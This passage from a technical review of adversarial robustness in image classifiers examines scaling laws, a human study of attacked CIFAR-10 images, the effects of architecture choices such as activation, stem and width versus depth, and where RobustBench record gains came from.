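The exact height of the plateau is uncertain. A more complicated formula the team fitted, which allows for overfitting to poor images, gave a loss floor of 0.52 for perfect images, or about 87% accuracy. Both figures come from extending a straight line between loss and accuracy well beyond the networks the team trained.

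Progress towards the plateau would also be extremely slow. The team's largest run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. With about 7,000 times as many (10²⁵) and one of the better existing generators, the predicted accuracy is only 80%. Even with unlimited perfect data, getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024.

### Smaller networks at equal computation

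Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that an earlier record network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. They used the same amount to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters. By the 7,822 × N × D formula, the smaller network can be trained on about 3.4 times as many images with the same computation. They then used more computation to train WRN-94-16 on 500 million images, some of them repeats.

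| Network | Parameters | Training computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (earlier record) | 267 million | Baseline | Not listed | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | Same as baseline | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | Larger | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The small network, WRN-82-8, scored 0.9 points higher and needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. The result is also a fair test of the law, because the team had fitted it without networks like this one, which have fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained on more than 10 million good images. The team left these networks out because the smallest of them did worse than the law predicted, but including them barely changed the fitted values.

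From WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16, robust accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.6. Errors fell by similar proportions, 8% on clean inputs and 7% under attack. The dataset grew along with the network, so network size alone does not explain either gain.

The law doesn't separate the effects of depth and width, because it depends only on the number of parameters. The equal-computation comparison doesn't separate them either. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the best share of depth, by their measure, is about 0.7. That share is 0.62 in WRN-82-8 and 0.41 in WRN-70-16. The smaller network, WRN-82-8, may therefore have gained from its shape as well as from the additional images. Its images also came from a different mix of generators.

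The formula for computation also assumes a fixed shape, a Wide ResNet whose three stages have the same number of blocks and the same widening factor. The redesigned networks of Huang, Lu and colleagues do almost twice as much computation per parameter, so their best balance between parameters and images could be different.

### Could people classify the attacked images?

A plateau below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or some attacked images might no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers classified each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, then later classified the original versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

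The human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the raters, so the attack had apparently added features of another animal or object. The other invalid images were unclear.

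If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

Three raters from one research group are too few for a precise estimate, and they knew what the study was about. The estimate also counts them as correct on all 7,371 images they never saw. The attack targeted the network, so the results don't measure how people would do against perturbations designed to fool humans.

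Removing the invalid images may also overstate the network's robustness. An image is invalid if one particular perturbation hid its class from people, but another perturbation within the limit might leave the class visible and still fool the network, which would be a genuine failure. The study is good evidence that a limit of 8/255 is large enough to hide the class of some CIFAR-10 images from people. The match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence, because the plateau changes by several points depending on the formula and the assumed image quality.

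### The clean-accuracy cost can shrink while the gap under attack remains

Xie and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less in a large ImageNet network than in a small one. Their SiLU ResNet-50 lost 7.1 points compared with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, while EfficientNet-L1 lost only 1.9. EfficientNets are convolutional networks scaled up by increasing depth, width and image resolution together.

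The table shows this drop in accuracy separately from the gap between clean and robust accuracy in the adversarially trained network. The robust accuracy figures use PGD-200 and are probably several points too high.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust | Clean-accuracy cost (points) | Gap under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 69.7% | 42.3% | 7.1 | 27.4 |
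| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 65.1% | 37.6% | – | 27.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | – | 79.8% | 57.0% | – | 22.8 |
| EfficientNet-L1 | – | 80.5% | 58.0% | – | 22.5 |
| EfficientNet-L1, improved training | 84.1% | 82.2% | 58.6% | 1.9 | 23.6 |

From ResNet-50 to the final EfficientNet-L1, the drop in clean accuracy from using adversarial rather than ordinary training shrank by almost three quarters, but the gap between the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean and perturbed images shrank by only a seventh. A small drop doesn't imply a small gap, because an ordinarily trained network has no drop by definition, even though an attack can reduce its accuracy to almost nothing.

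Within the EfficientNet family, robust accuracy rose by 19.4 points from B0 to B7, and clean accuracy rose by 14.7. The last step, from B7 to L1, added only 1.0 point of robust accuracy and 0.7 of clean accuracy. When Xie and colleagues increased the depth, width and resolution of ResNet-50 together, robust accuracy rose by 8.9 points and clean accuracy by 8.5. Larger images alone raised both by up to two points, so not all of these gains come from more layers or channels.

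The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 7.1 to 1.9 points, but this fall doesn't isolate the effect of size either. EfficientNet-L1 has a different architecture, and its final version trained for twice as long, with stronger image augmentation, early stopping and weight averaging. The training changes raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by only 0.6, so they widened the gap between the two.

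Bunzel's comparison is broader, but it doesn't sort networks by size. It pairs each of 30 ImageNet networks with an ordinary counterpart that has the same or a closely related basic architecture. The 30 networks averaged 8.5 points lower in clean accuracy than their counterparts, with individual results ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

His figures for large CIFAR networks are less reliable because baselines from ordinary training are often missing. He reports a 20.2-point drop in clean accuracy for a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100, but he measures it from 95.34%, which is WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Measured from the 80.75% he lists for an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the drop would be 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10, where the 95.34% baseline does apply, Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 is only 1.7 points lower on clean images but loses another 20 points under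 attack.

### Why clean accuracy is easier to gain

One explanation is that many useful features of an image are too faint to survive an attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove that this can make robust classification far harder to learn. In their example, each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last is tiny, but its sign always equals the label.

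An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly using only the last coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function that maps the other coordinates to the label. Those coordinates have 2^(d−1) combinations, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another. A robust classifier exists, but any learner that has seen only a small fraction of the combinations will do little better than chance under attack.

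Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them alone still classified about 85% of test images correctly. When they kept the first 16 components and those after the first 512, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

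They also measured how robustness changes with the amount of training data. Their networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, here for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with computation held constant, doubling the number of images added about five points of guaranteed accuracy. Extra computation without extra data added much less, and its benefit levelled off.

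Their networks could also fit the training images almost perfectly under attack, so capacity did not limit them. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' law, in which a larger network brings limited gains unless the dataset grows with it. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful once there is far more data.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from random noise and change it until a network assigns it to a chosen class with at least 90% probability. From many such images, they measure how many independent directions the class occupies. For an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, a class occupied about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class by the same measure. A class that occupies so many directions is likely to have a region close to any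 image.

Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower, but even the most robust networks remained far from the dimension of natural images. That would help explain how a network can classify clean images well and still be easy to attack. The correlation doesn't prove that lowering the dimension causes robustness. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold is stricter for them and may account for part of the correlation.

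### Scaling results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies find larger benefits from size, but they measure other kinds of robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, most of them without adversarial training. They applied visible changes such as colour shifts, geometric masks and artistic styles, without using the models' gradients. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after such a change. It fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data.

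Larger models in this set usually had more training data too. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of size was 12.5 points and the effect of data only 0.5. None of these attacks searches for the worst small perturbation, so the result may not contradict Prach and Lampert's, though it appears to be the opposite. A model that recognizes a fox behind a pattern of shapes may still fail under PGD, and the team leaves gradient-based attacks to future work.

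*LipNeXt* (2026) introduces a network for guaranteed robustness that has no convolutions and keeps improving as it grows to more than a billion parameters. The gains from enlarging earlier designs levelled off quickly, so architecture can limit how much extra size helps. These networks must satisfy strict limits on how fast their outputs change with their inputs, so an adversarially trained Wide ResNet may not improve in the same way.

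In text classification, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses adversarially trained spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It measures the computation needed to reduce the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided search for text that causes mistakes, to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. Larger models needed less computation relative to the amount used in their original training. They learned from fewer adversarial examples, although each round of training took more computation. When training used only a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model of any size reached the target.

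## Do the findings hold for modern ImageNet architectures and transformers?

Larger networks are usually more robust among modern architectures too. But changing the training recipe can shift one network's robust accuracy by more than ten points, so it is hard to attribute robustness to any single part of the design. None of the studies below trains the same ConvNeXt or transformer once with GELU and once with ReLU, so none directly measures the activation function's effect in these architectures.

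A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each block mixes information between tokens through attention, which computes weighted averages of them, and then passes every token through a small two-layer network with GELU between the layers. ConvNeXt keeps convolutions but borrows features from transformers, including GELU, a single activation per block and a first layer that works on non-overlapping patches.

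Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of tokens. Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with the plain ViT. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained much larger ViTs on more than a billion captioned images from the web. The table gives their main results at ε = 4/255, with two ResNet-50s for comparison. A convolutional stem uses several small convolutions in place of the patch layer at the start of the network.

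| Network | Parameters | Starting weights | Training attack steps | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 25 million | Random | 3 | 65.9% | 33.2% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 25 million | Random | 1 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | Random | 1 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 million | Random | 1 | 74.0% | 45.2% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 million | Random | 2 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
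| ConvNeXt-T (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal) | 29 million | Random | 1 | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23 million | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 2 | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 million | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 3 | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87 million | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 2 | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 million | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 3 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
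| ViT-H/14 | about 630 million | Adversarial pre-training on web images | 2, then 3 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | Adversarial pre-training on web images | 2, then 3 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

(Wang and colleagues list ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, but that is the size of the smaller ViT-L.)

### The same network under different recipes

The robustness of ConvNeXt-T depends heavily on how it is trained. When Peng and colleagues trained it with the fast one-step method they used for ResNets, it scored 10.5% under PGD-10, compared with 30.4% for a ReLU ResNet-50. They attributed the low score to the optimizer, the learning rate and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal could not adversarially train it with the recipe its designers used for ordinary training, but with their own recipe it reached 44.4% under AutoAttack. Singh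 and colleagues got 48.6% from the same architecture. All of these ConvNeXt-T networks used GELU, so a smooth activation is not enough by itself to make a network robust.

XCiT-S12 had a similar history. Under the usual transformer recipe it scored 28.7%, below either ResNet-50 in the table. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal then made three changes, one after another:

- Raising the perturbation limit gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points.
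- Dropping the heavy augmentation, which includes blending images together and erasing parts of them, added 9.4 points.
- Increasing weight decay tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, added 3.0 points.

The new recipe also changed which architecture looked better. DeiT-S, a plain transformer, led XCiT-S12 by 32.7% to 28.7% under the old recipe but trailed it by 37.9% to 41.8% under the new one.

Singh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation. Heavy augmentation added 4.9 points to their ConvNeXt-T, but they started from a fully trained ordinary classifier. When they started from random weights, it made training fail for them too. The best weight decay also differed. At 0.5, the value that suited XCiT, their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. A recipe that works for one starting point or architecture can therefore fail for another, and a comparison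 that uses one fixed recipe may mostly measure how well that recipe suits each network.

The recipe also affects how well the training attack works. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found that during training, attacks with few steps were more effective against XCiT under the light recipe than against XCiT under the usual recipe or a GELU ResNet-50. All three networks have smooth activations, so other factors must also affect whether an attack with few steps finds good perturbations.

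### Swapping only the stem

Singh and colleagues ran the clearest single-component test in this group. They trained three architectures with a patch stem and with a convolutional stem, and repeated the comparison as they improved the training recipe. The third architecture, isotropic ConvNeXt, is laid out like a ViT but uses convolutions instead of attention. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

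| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% → 37.6% | 31.7% → 33.5% | 31.8% → 34.4% |
| Starting from an ordinary classifier | 41.6% → 42.2% | 38.9% → 41.8% | 39.1% → 44.3% |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 46.5% → 47.5% | 38.5% → 42.1% | 39.2% → 44.0% |
| With 300 epochs as well | 48.6% → 49.5% | 44.2% → 45.9% | 44.0% → 48.1% |

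Replacing the stem added 2.6 to 5.2 points to ViT-S but at most one point to ConvNeXt-T. Training improvements added 11.5 points to ConvNeXt-T with its original stem, over ten times its largest gain from replacing the stem.

A plausible reason for the difference is that ViT-S compresses a 16 × 16 patch in a single linear step, while ConvNeXt-T starts from 4 × 4 patches. But some of the benefit comes from the new stem's capacity. In ViT-S, the stem has four convolutional layers, each followed by normalization and GELU, and adds 8% to the computation. When Singh and colleagues made its middle layers narrower, accuracy dropped from 43.3% to 41.1%, about halfway back to the 39.2% reached with the patch stem.

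Peng and colleagues also found that widening the stem at the start of a ReLU ResNet-50 from 64 to 96 channels raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.5 points and added only 10,000 parameters. In the same network, a stem of non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches scored 31.7%, and letting the patches overlap as much as possible raised this to 33.2%.

The stem had a larger effect on attacks that the networks had not trained against. Under an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the final ConvNeXt-T scored 38.0% with a patch stem and 48.4% with a convolutional stem. InternImage, another recent convolutional network, has a convolutional stem by default. Replacing it with a patch stem left robust accuracy at 47.0% and lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack by 1.3 points. The benefit of a convolutional stem evidently depends on the rest of the network.

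In the table's patch-stem results, isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S score within 0.7 points of each other in every row. The two models are almost equal in size and differ mainly in that ConvNeXt-S uses convolution and ViT-S uses attention. ConvNeXt-T, which shrinks the image in stages as a ResNet does, scores 2.7 to 8.0 points higher than isotropic ConvNeXt-S at similar computation. It also has 28% more parameters, so the staged layout may not explain the whole gap, but layout seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

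### Swapping only the activation

Peng and colleagues' redesign of ResNet-50 is the closest substitute for a GELU–ReLU swap experiment in a modern network. They added their changes one at a time, leaving the activation until last. One of the changes is the squeeze-and-excitation block, a small network that uses the average value of each channel to rescale the channels. They trained every version with the fast one-step method on ImageNet and tested it with PGD-10.

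| Change | Accuracy after the change | Gain in sequence (points) | Gain when added alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 30.6% | – | – |
| New depths and widths | 33.9% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| New stem | 34.9% | 1.0 | 2.5 for later downsampling, 1.5 for extra width |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.7% | 3.2 | 3.5 |

SiLU helped nearly as much in the redesigned network as in the original, whereas the stem lost most of its benefit once the depths and widths had changed. The benefit of a smooth activation therefore extends beyond old-fashioned ResNets. It accounts for about a third of the total 9.1-point improvement. However, the figure comes from one-step training, which probably favours smooth functions, and from a fairly weak test attack.

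A second comparison shows a smaller advantage for GELU. For perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3.0, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal list a robust accuracy of 35.6% for a GELU ResNet-50 and 34.8% for the ReLU network of Salman and colleagues. The GELU network's lead in clean accuracy was larger, at 3.3 points. As with the earlier ResNet-50 comparisons, the two networks came from different laboratories.

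ConvNeXt has other differences from ResNets that interact with the activation function. It uses one activation per block, and in Peng and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 lost almost six points when cut to one ReLU per block. Yet ConvNeXt is among the most robust designs of its size. Either GELU or ConvNeXt's wider hidden layers may make fewer activations tolerable, but we can't determine which by adding up single-component results from ResNets.

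Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that smooth networks need very few attack steps for most of their training. They first trained ViT-B on small images for 200 epochs and then on full-sized images for 20. Using one, two or three attack steps in the long first phase gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% accuracy under PGD-20. The number of steps mattered a little more in the short second phase, where one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%. The gradient-quality explanation predicts these results for a GELU network. However, the experiment would support that explanation only if a ReLU version of the same ViT did clearly worse with one step, and they did not train a ReLU version.

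A designer can reasonably keep GELU in a ConvNeXt or ViT, since networks that use it reach the best known results. But those results don't measure how much GELU itself contributes.

### Why did Peng and colleagues gain more on ImageNet?

Peng and colleagues summarize their gains under AutoAttack as 4 to 9 points on ImageNet and 1 to 3 on CIFAR. But the three ImageNet gains they list for AutoAttack are 6.5, 6.9 and 9.2 points, and the CIFAR-10 gains range from 0.3 to 3.5.

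| Original network | ImageNet, standard objective | CIFAR-10, standard objective | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, a million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +9.2 | +1.0 | +1.3 | – |
| ResNet-101 | +6.5 | – | – | – |
| WRN-101-2 | +6.9 | – | – | – |
| WRN-28-10 | – | +3.5 | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| WRN-34-12 | – | +2.4 | – | +2.9 |
| WRN-70-16 | – | +1.9 | – | +1.3 |

The first row is the most useful because it uses the same starting network, ResNet-50, and the same objective on both datasets. The gain was nine times as large on ImageNet, so a weaker starting network can't fully explain the difference.

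The activation probably explains part of the gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. SiLU added more than three points in the ImageNet redesign, while smooth functions rarely add more than 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The stem may explain a little more, because a 32 × 32 image leaves little to shrink before the first block. But squeeze-and-excitation applies equally to both datasets, and it added only about 0.75 points under AutoAttack in a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.1 points under PGD-10 on ImageNet. The datasets themselves must therefore matter too.

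One possible explanation is overfitting on CIFAR-10, which may also limit the benefit of smooth activations there. The WRN-28-10 results partly fit this explanation, since the gain was 0.3 points with TRADES and 3.5 with a million synthetic images. But the gain was also 3.5 points with the standard objective and no synthetic images. And for WRN-70-16, the gain fell from 1.3 points with one million synthetic images to 0.4 with 50 million. Another possible explanation is network size relative to the task, since the gains on both datasets were smaller for the largest networks than for some of the smaller ones.

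Extra computation could inflate the ImageNet gains as well. Singh and colleagues list an earlier network from Peng's group, RobArch-S, which has 26 million parameters and almost exactly the same accuracy as the redesigned ResNet-50. RobArch-S needs 6.3 billion operations per image, 54% more than the original ResNet-50. Nobody has run the redesign at equal computation on both datasets to see how much of the difference remains.

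### Width and depth in ConvNeXt and transformers

No study here varies width and depth over a full grid in a transformer, as Gowal and colleagues did for Wide ResNets. Partial comparisons are still possible, because several standard model sizes differ from the next size up only in width or only in depth.

ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S have the same number of channels in each stage, but ConvNeXt-S has 27 blocks in its third stage and ConvNeXt-T has 9. ConvNeXt-B has as many blocks as ConvNeXt-S and a third more channels. ViT-S, ViT-M and ViT-B all have 12 blocks, with token embeddings of 384, 512 and 768 dimensions. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained all six models for 50 epochs with two attack steps and heavy augmentation, starting from classifiers that had been trained normally.

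| Step | What changes | Increase in parameters | Gain, patch stem (points) | Gain, convolutional stem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T to S | Depth | 1.75 times | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S to B | Width | 1.77 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ViT-S to M | Width | 1.76 times | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| ViT-M to B | Width | 2.23 times | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Adding depth to ConvNeXt helped more than twice as much as adding width for the same proportional growth, but diminishing returns could explain most of the difference. Depth was increased first, when there was more to gain, and the ViTs gained about as much or more over the same range of sizes from width alone. A fair test would need a ConvNeXt with as many blocks as T and enough channels to match S in size.

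Each result comes from a single run, and the training recipes differ. Larger networks used smaller batches, and ViT-M started from a classifier that a different group had trained with lighter augmentation. Short training also hurts ViT-S more than usual. With the patch stem, extending training from 50 to 300 epochs improved it by 4.8 points. The gain from ViT-S to ViT-M therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of width.

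A wide network may need a stronger training attack to benefit from its size, even when its activation is smooth. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained three versions of XCiT, S12, M12 and L12, which have 12 blocks each and differ in width. With one-step training, robust accuracy was 41.8% for S12, 45.2% for M12 and 43.8% for L12, the widest. Two-step training raised L12 to 47.6%. Under PGD-10, a weaker test, the one-step L12 had looked slightly better than M12 (52.2% to 51.5%), so that test alone would have hidden the problem. The researchers did not train M12 with two steps, so part of L12's final 2.4-point lead over it may come from the stronger training attack.

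These transformer results don't show the effect of depth alone, because the larger ViTs of Wang and colleagues are both deeper and wider, and their training data and image sizes often change too. Width clearly can raise robustness in a transformer, but it is unknown whether the 7 : 3 rule or Peng and colleagues' range of ratios has any counterpart there.

### What changes at very large scale

Wang and colleagues found that increasing model size helped much more when they also enlarged the dataset. On ordinary ImageNet, with its 1.3 million images, ViT-L scored 54.7% under PGD-20, and ViT-H, with twice the parameters, scored only 54.9%. When they added ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, and trained for longer, ViT-L reached 58.3% and ViT-H 60.5%. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, in which network and dataset should grow at about the same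 rate.

ViT-L gained 1.4 points from the larger dataset even when the total number of images seen in training stayed the same. Training on three times as many small images then added 2.2 points.

The better-performing architecture also changed. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5% when trained on ImageNet alone, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5% when 400 million web images were added. A ranking from ImageNet-sized experiments may therefore not hold at a much larger training scale. The reversal doesn't prove that transformers make better use of data, because ViT-L has about 50% more parameters than ConvNeXt-L, and the shrunken images in the first phase of training may suit one design better than the other.

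ViT-g's 71.0% was 11.4 points above the previous best and took about twelve times as much training computation. A year later, Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% on ImageNet in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025). They credit synthetic images and larger models for the result, and had to counter swings in the loss that led to overfitting.

Transformers have since caught up on CIFAR-10 as well. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained plain ViTs with ten-step TRADES and 50 million synthetic images, using patches of 2 × 2 pixels. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for WRN-70-16, which has three times as many parameters. The synthetic images were essential, since in a shorter run tested with PGD-40, the same ViT scored 56.9%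 when trained on CIFAR-10's own images and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic.

The optimizer mattered just as much for ViT-B/2, which reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for Wide ResNets, compared with 94.4% with Lion. Switching a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) to Lion changed its robust accuracy by just 0.1 points.

The transformer design's advantage in robustness is less certain than the title suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller network, WRN-82-8, has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/2 and scored 71.6%, although it saw more images. The best transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, 1.3 points above their WRN-94-16. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, both networks saw about 500 million images. But ViT-L/2 applies its roughly 300 million weights to each of 256 tokens, or about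 77 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with about 53 billion for WRN-94-16. The extra computation could account for the 1.3-point lead.

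## How much leaderboard progress comes from architecture rather than the training objective?

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2017. Architecture accounts for only about 2 to 5 of those points, and the choice of training objective for even less. Most of the rise came from extra training images and better settings for existing training methods.

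### The record since 2017

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was the WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The list did not include the transformer that reached 74.97% in 2025. The table shows the main steps from Mądry and colleagues' network to the WRN-94-16, measured by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Year | Network | Extra images | Main changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
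|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-34-10 | None | Standard objective | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10 | None | TRADES, better training settings | 84.92% | 53.08% | 9.04 |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | Real | Extra images | 89.69% | 59.53% | 6.45 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Real | Larger network, SiLU, weight averaging, better use of the extra images | 91.10% | 65.88% | 6.35 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | Real | Image augmentation | 92.23% | 66.58% | 0.70 |
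| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | Better image generator, many more images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 4.11 |
| 2023 | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | Network design | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.38 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | More images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.64 |

The network stayed the same or shrank in four of the seven steps, which together account for 20.3 of the 29.7 points gained. The other three steps changed the architecture and added 9.4 points, but only one of them, which added 0.38 points, changed the architecture alone.

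In the first step, TRADES gained nine points on the same WRN-34-10, but later results suggest that most of this gain came from training settings other than the objective. Gowal and colleagues trained a slightly smaller network, a WRN-28-10, with the standard objective and early stopping. It averaged 50.8% over ten runs, 6.8 points above the 2017 network. Switching to TRADES added only 1.1 points.

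Results for a single architecture also show how much training matters. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 rose from 59.5% in 2019 to 67.7% in 2024. An 18-layer network trained on 100 million synthetic images reached 58.5% in 2021, over 14 points more than the much larger network of 2017.

### The 2020 record, taken apart

The 2020 step is the easiest to analyse because Gowal and colleagues also used their new recipe to train networks the same size as the previous record holders, both with and without extra images.

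| | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 53.74% (WRN-34-20) | 59.53% (WRN-28-10) |
| New recipe, same size | 56.86% (+3.12) | 62.80% (+3.27) |
| New recipe, WRN-70-16 | 57.20% (+0.34) | 65.88% (+3.08) |
| Total gain | 3.46 | 6.35 |

When the networks were the same size, 90% of the gain remained without extra images and only 51% with them. These percentages greatly overstate how much more size matters with extra images, because the two comparisons start from very different networks. Without extra images, the starting network is WRN-34-20, which already has 186 million parameters, so moving to WRN-70-16 multiplies the count by only 1.4. With extra images, the starting network is WRN-28-10, and moving to WRN-70-16 multiplies the count by 7.3. Each doubling of the parameters added about 0.7 points without extra images and 1.1 with them.

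The new recipe also replaced ReLU with SiLU, so networks of equal size still differ in architecture. SiLU alone had added 0.8 points without extra images according to the paper's text (0.6 according to its table) and 1.1 with them. If those gains carried over, size and activation together account for about 1 of the 3.46 points gained without extra images and 4.2 of the 6.35 gained with them. Architecture's share of this step could therefore range from about 30% to 66%, depending on the starting network and the data.

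TRADES can't explain any of the 6.35 points, because the previous record with extra images already used it. The choice of images explains some of the improvement, since robust accuracy fell by 0.8 points when Gowal and colleagues trained their WRN-70-16 on the extra images from the 2019 record instead of their own selection.

### Gains from single changes

The same team measured several changes separately on WRN-28-10, starting from the standard objective. The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in points.

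| Change | Without extra images (baseline 50.80%) | With extra images (baseline 58.41%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| TRADES, with an attack that maximizes the ordinary loss | +1.96 | +0.57 |
| Standard objective, training limit raised to 9.6/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| Larger share of extra images in each batch | – | +0.95 |
| Learning rate lowered along a cosine curve instead of in steps | −3.31 | −0.54 |

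Without extra images, TRADES is only 0.1 points better than the standard objective trained with a slightly larger perturbation limit, so its advantage depends on how carefully the standard objective is tuned. A poor learning-rate schedule can lose three times as many points as TRADES gains. However, Debenedetti and colleagues calculate that TRADES adds only about 8% to the computation when training uses ten attack steps, while moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the computation by more than seven.

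Adding these gains together doesn't reliably predict what a combination will do. Without extra images, the gains from TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU add up to 3.3 points, or 3.1 with the table's figure for SiLU. Gowal and colleagues' own WRN-34-20 scored 52.91% with the standard objective, and their full recipe scored 56.82% on the same tests, a gain of 3.91 points. The full recipe also used larger batches, which may account for some of the difference. The 3.12 points that remained at equal size are measured from another group's network, so their closeness to both sums is a coincidence.

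Two changes can improve results by less than the sum of their separate gains if they solve the same problem. Weight averaging and extra images both reduce overfitting, which probably explains why averaging gains only half as much with extra images. One change can also make another useful. The cosine schedule hurt a WRN-28-10, but it beat the stepped schedule by 0.24 points on a WRN-70-16 with weight averaging and extra images.

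Suppose one change gains a points alone, another gains b, and the two together gain a + b + c. The extra term c, which may be negative, can't be attributed to either change alone. In a leaderboard history, c appears as part of the gain from whichever change came second, so the apparent importance of each change depends on the order in which researchers tried them.

### What a ranking of factors can show

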